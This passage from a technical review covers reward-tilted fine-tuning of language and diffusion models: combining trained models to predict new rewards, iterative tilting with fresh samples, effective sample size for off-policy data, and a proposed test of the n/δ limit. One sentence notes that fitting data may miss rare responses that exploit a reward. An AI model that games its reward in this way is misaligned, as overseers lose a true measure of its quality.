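In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) build such combinations and compare them with models trained directly on the combined reward. Given a new reward, they fit a₁ and a₂ by regression on a small set of scored responses. They apply the formula one token at a time, which only approximates the exact rule for whole responses.

The predictions were often close to the results of direct training. In a test with maths rewards for correctness and length, the predicted model's accuracy was within 1.3 points of the trained model's, and its average length was within 15 tokens. When the existing models had learned from reward models, the combination achieved 78% to 108% of the reward gain from direct training. For all 43 combined rewards where the existing models had trained on their own fresh responses, the combination was closer than the base model to the directly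 trained model. This was true for only 13 of the 32 combined rewards where the existing models had learned from fixed pairs of base responses.

The size of the change was harder to predict than its direction. Some training methods discard the scale of the reward, so the trained models moved about equally far whatever the reward, and Hamidieh and colleagues had to rescale the combined change to match. With such methods, 1/β does not reliably measure the size of the tilt that training produces.

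Another result suggests that these models are not exact tilts. The log ratio of an exact tilt to its base model is linear in the reward, so the log ratios of a set of exact tilts should vary in as many directions as their rewards. Across 20 models, the log ratios varied in only about half as many effective directions as the rewards. Training for different rewards apparently produced some of the same changes.

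This overlap makes it possible to predict the effect of some rewards that are not combinations of the old ones. Hamidieh and colleagues first check how well the existing models' log ratios predict the new reward on held-out responses. They call this coverage, in a different sense from the one used so far. They count a prediction as a failure if it recovers less than half of the reward gain and is no closer to the trained model than the base model is. When coverage was good, 3 of 23 predictions failed, compared with 15 of 27 when it was poor.

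The method could supply fresh responses for experts to rate before anyone trains the new model. But the responses used for fitting may not include the rare ones that exploit a reward, so a good score does not rule out over-optimisation.

### Small tilts with fresh samples

Training can avoid extreme weights by drawing new samples along the way. In *Discrete Tilt Matching*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. They point out that reweighting base samples for the whole tilt at once gives highly variable weights and can make the model collapse onto a few outputs. They therefore increase δ in small steps of size h. At each step they sample responses from the current model, weight them by exp(h × reward) and train the next model on the weighted responses.

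*Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning* (Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise. For a small step, the change the network must learn is roughly the step size times a covariance with the reward. The error of this approximation is proportional to the square of the step size, so splitting a tilt into s steps leaves a total error of order 1/s.

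An example with normal rewards shows how much fresh samples help. Let the base rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the total tilt be δ = 3. A tilt of size h shifts the mean by h and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so each of s equal steps has

E[w²] = exp(δ²/s²)

Suppose a total budget of 10,000 responses is divided equally among the steps. After each step, an idealised training run produces a normal distribution centred on the estimated mean, so the errors of successive steps add up.

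| Steps | Responses per step | Effective sample size per step | Standard error of the final mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 527 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 2,500 | 1,424 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 914 | 0.11 |

Two steps are far better than one, and four are best. With more steps, each step has fewer responses and more errors accumulate. Chen and colleagues found a similar tradeoff on arithmetic puzzles, where a step size of 6 worked better than 1.5, 3 or 12 with the same total computation.

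Splitting the tilt into steps helps only if new responses are drawn along the way. With a fixed sample, the weights from successive steps multiply to exp(δ × reward), the weight for the whole tilt. New draws help because they include high-reward responses that the base model almost never produces. In the example, these responses need only reward scores, so expert ratings can wait until the final model.

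### Old data during training

In practice, training also reuses responses from slightly earlier versions of the model. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) uses effective sample size to decide how much influence such data should have. The method divides each token's probability under the current model by its probability when the response was generated, then computes the effective sample size of these ratios as a share of the number of tokens. This share caps the weight of each token, and one minus the share sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the model that generated the data, so old data lose influence gradually, without a fixed cut-off.

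Each configuration was run only once, and the results were mixed. When an 8-billion-parameter model generated responses at lower numerical precision than it used in training, ordinary GRPO reached a reward of 0.54 and then fell below 0.1. The adaptive method reached 0.55 and stayed above 0.49 for most of the remaining steps. When the model sampled responses at a low temperature, both methods collapsed. The recorded probabilities ignored the temperature, so the effective sample size could not reflect the mismatch.

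The effective sample size can be high for each token but too low for whole responses to be reweighted. If it is 99% per token, the mean squared ratio is about 1.01 per token. Over 1,000 independent tokens, that compounds to about 21,000, so 10,000 old responses have an effective sample size of about 0.5. Fakoor and colleagues avoid this growth by weighting each token only by its own ratio, and accept that this biases the training update.

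Cao, Yuan and Xie (*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, 2026) explain how a KL penalty lets training use old responses without importance weights. Under the exact tilt, r − β log(π/π0) has the same value, β log Z, for every response to a prompt. A training method can therefore take old responses from any model, compute this quantity for each and adjust the current model until the values are equal for each prompt. This can find the tilt without estimating an average over the tilted model's responses, but it does not measure how good that model is. Cao and colleagues prove performance guarantees only under coverage conditions.

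### A direct test of n/δ

A direct test would hold n fixed, vary δ and compare reweighted estimates with the true mean outcome. Quantile rewards suit this test because, in theory, they give an effective sample size of about 2n/δ for noisy ratings. The first stage needs no training, because one can sample from the exact tilt by drawing new base responses and keeping each with probability exp(−δ(1 − reward)). About one in δ is kept, so even δ = 100 is practical. The average rating of the kept responses estimates the true mean.

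The experimenter would then draw repeated samples of, say, 1,000 rated base responses and calculate a reweighted estimate from each. The effective sample size is the variance of the fresh ratings divided by the mean squared error of these estimates. With fifty separate samples, the experimenter could estimate the mean squared error to within about 20%. On logarithmic axes, the effective sample size should fall along a straight line with slope −1 at large δ, but if the raw scores have a normal upper tail, it should fall more and more steeply.

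A second stage would replace the exact tilt with networks trained at the corresponding values of β. If the estimates worked for the exact tilt but failed for the networks, the failure would be due to imperfect training rather than the statistical limit.

None of the studies described so far includes this experiment. Aouad and colleagues varied the tilt, but they reweighted a single pool of responses for each prompt and had no fresh responses to check the results against. Mittal and colleagues trained models at several values of β but measured only accuracy. Bhatnagar compared fresh samples from both models and estimated the size of the tilt, but used public checkpoints that had not been trained with a graded series of penalties.
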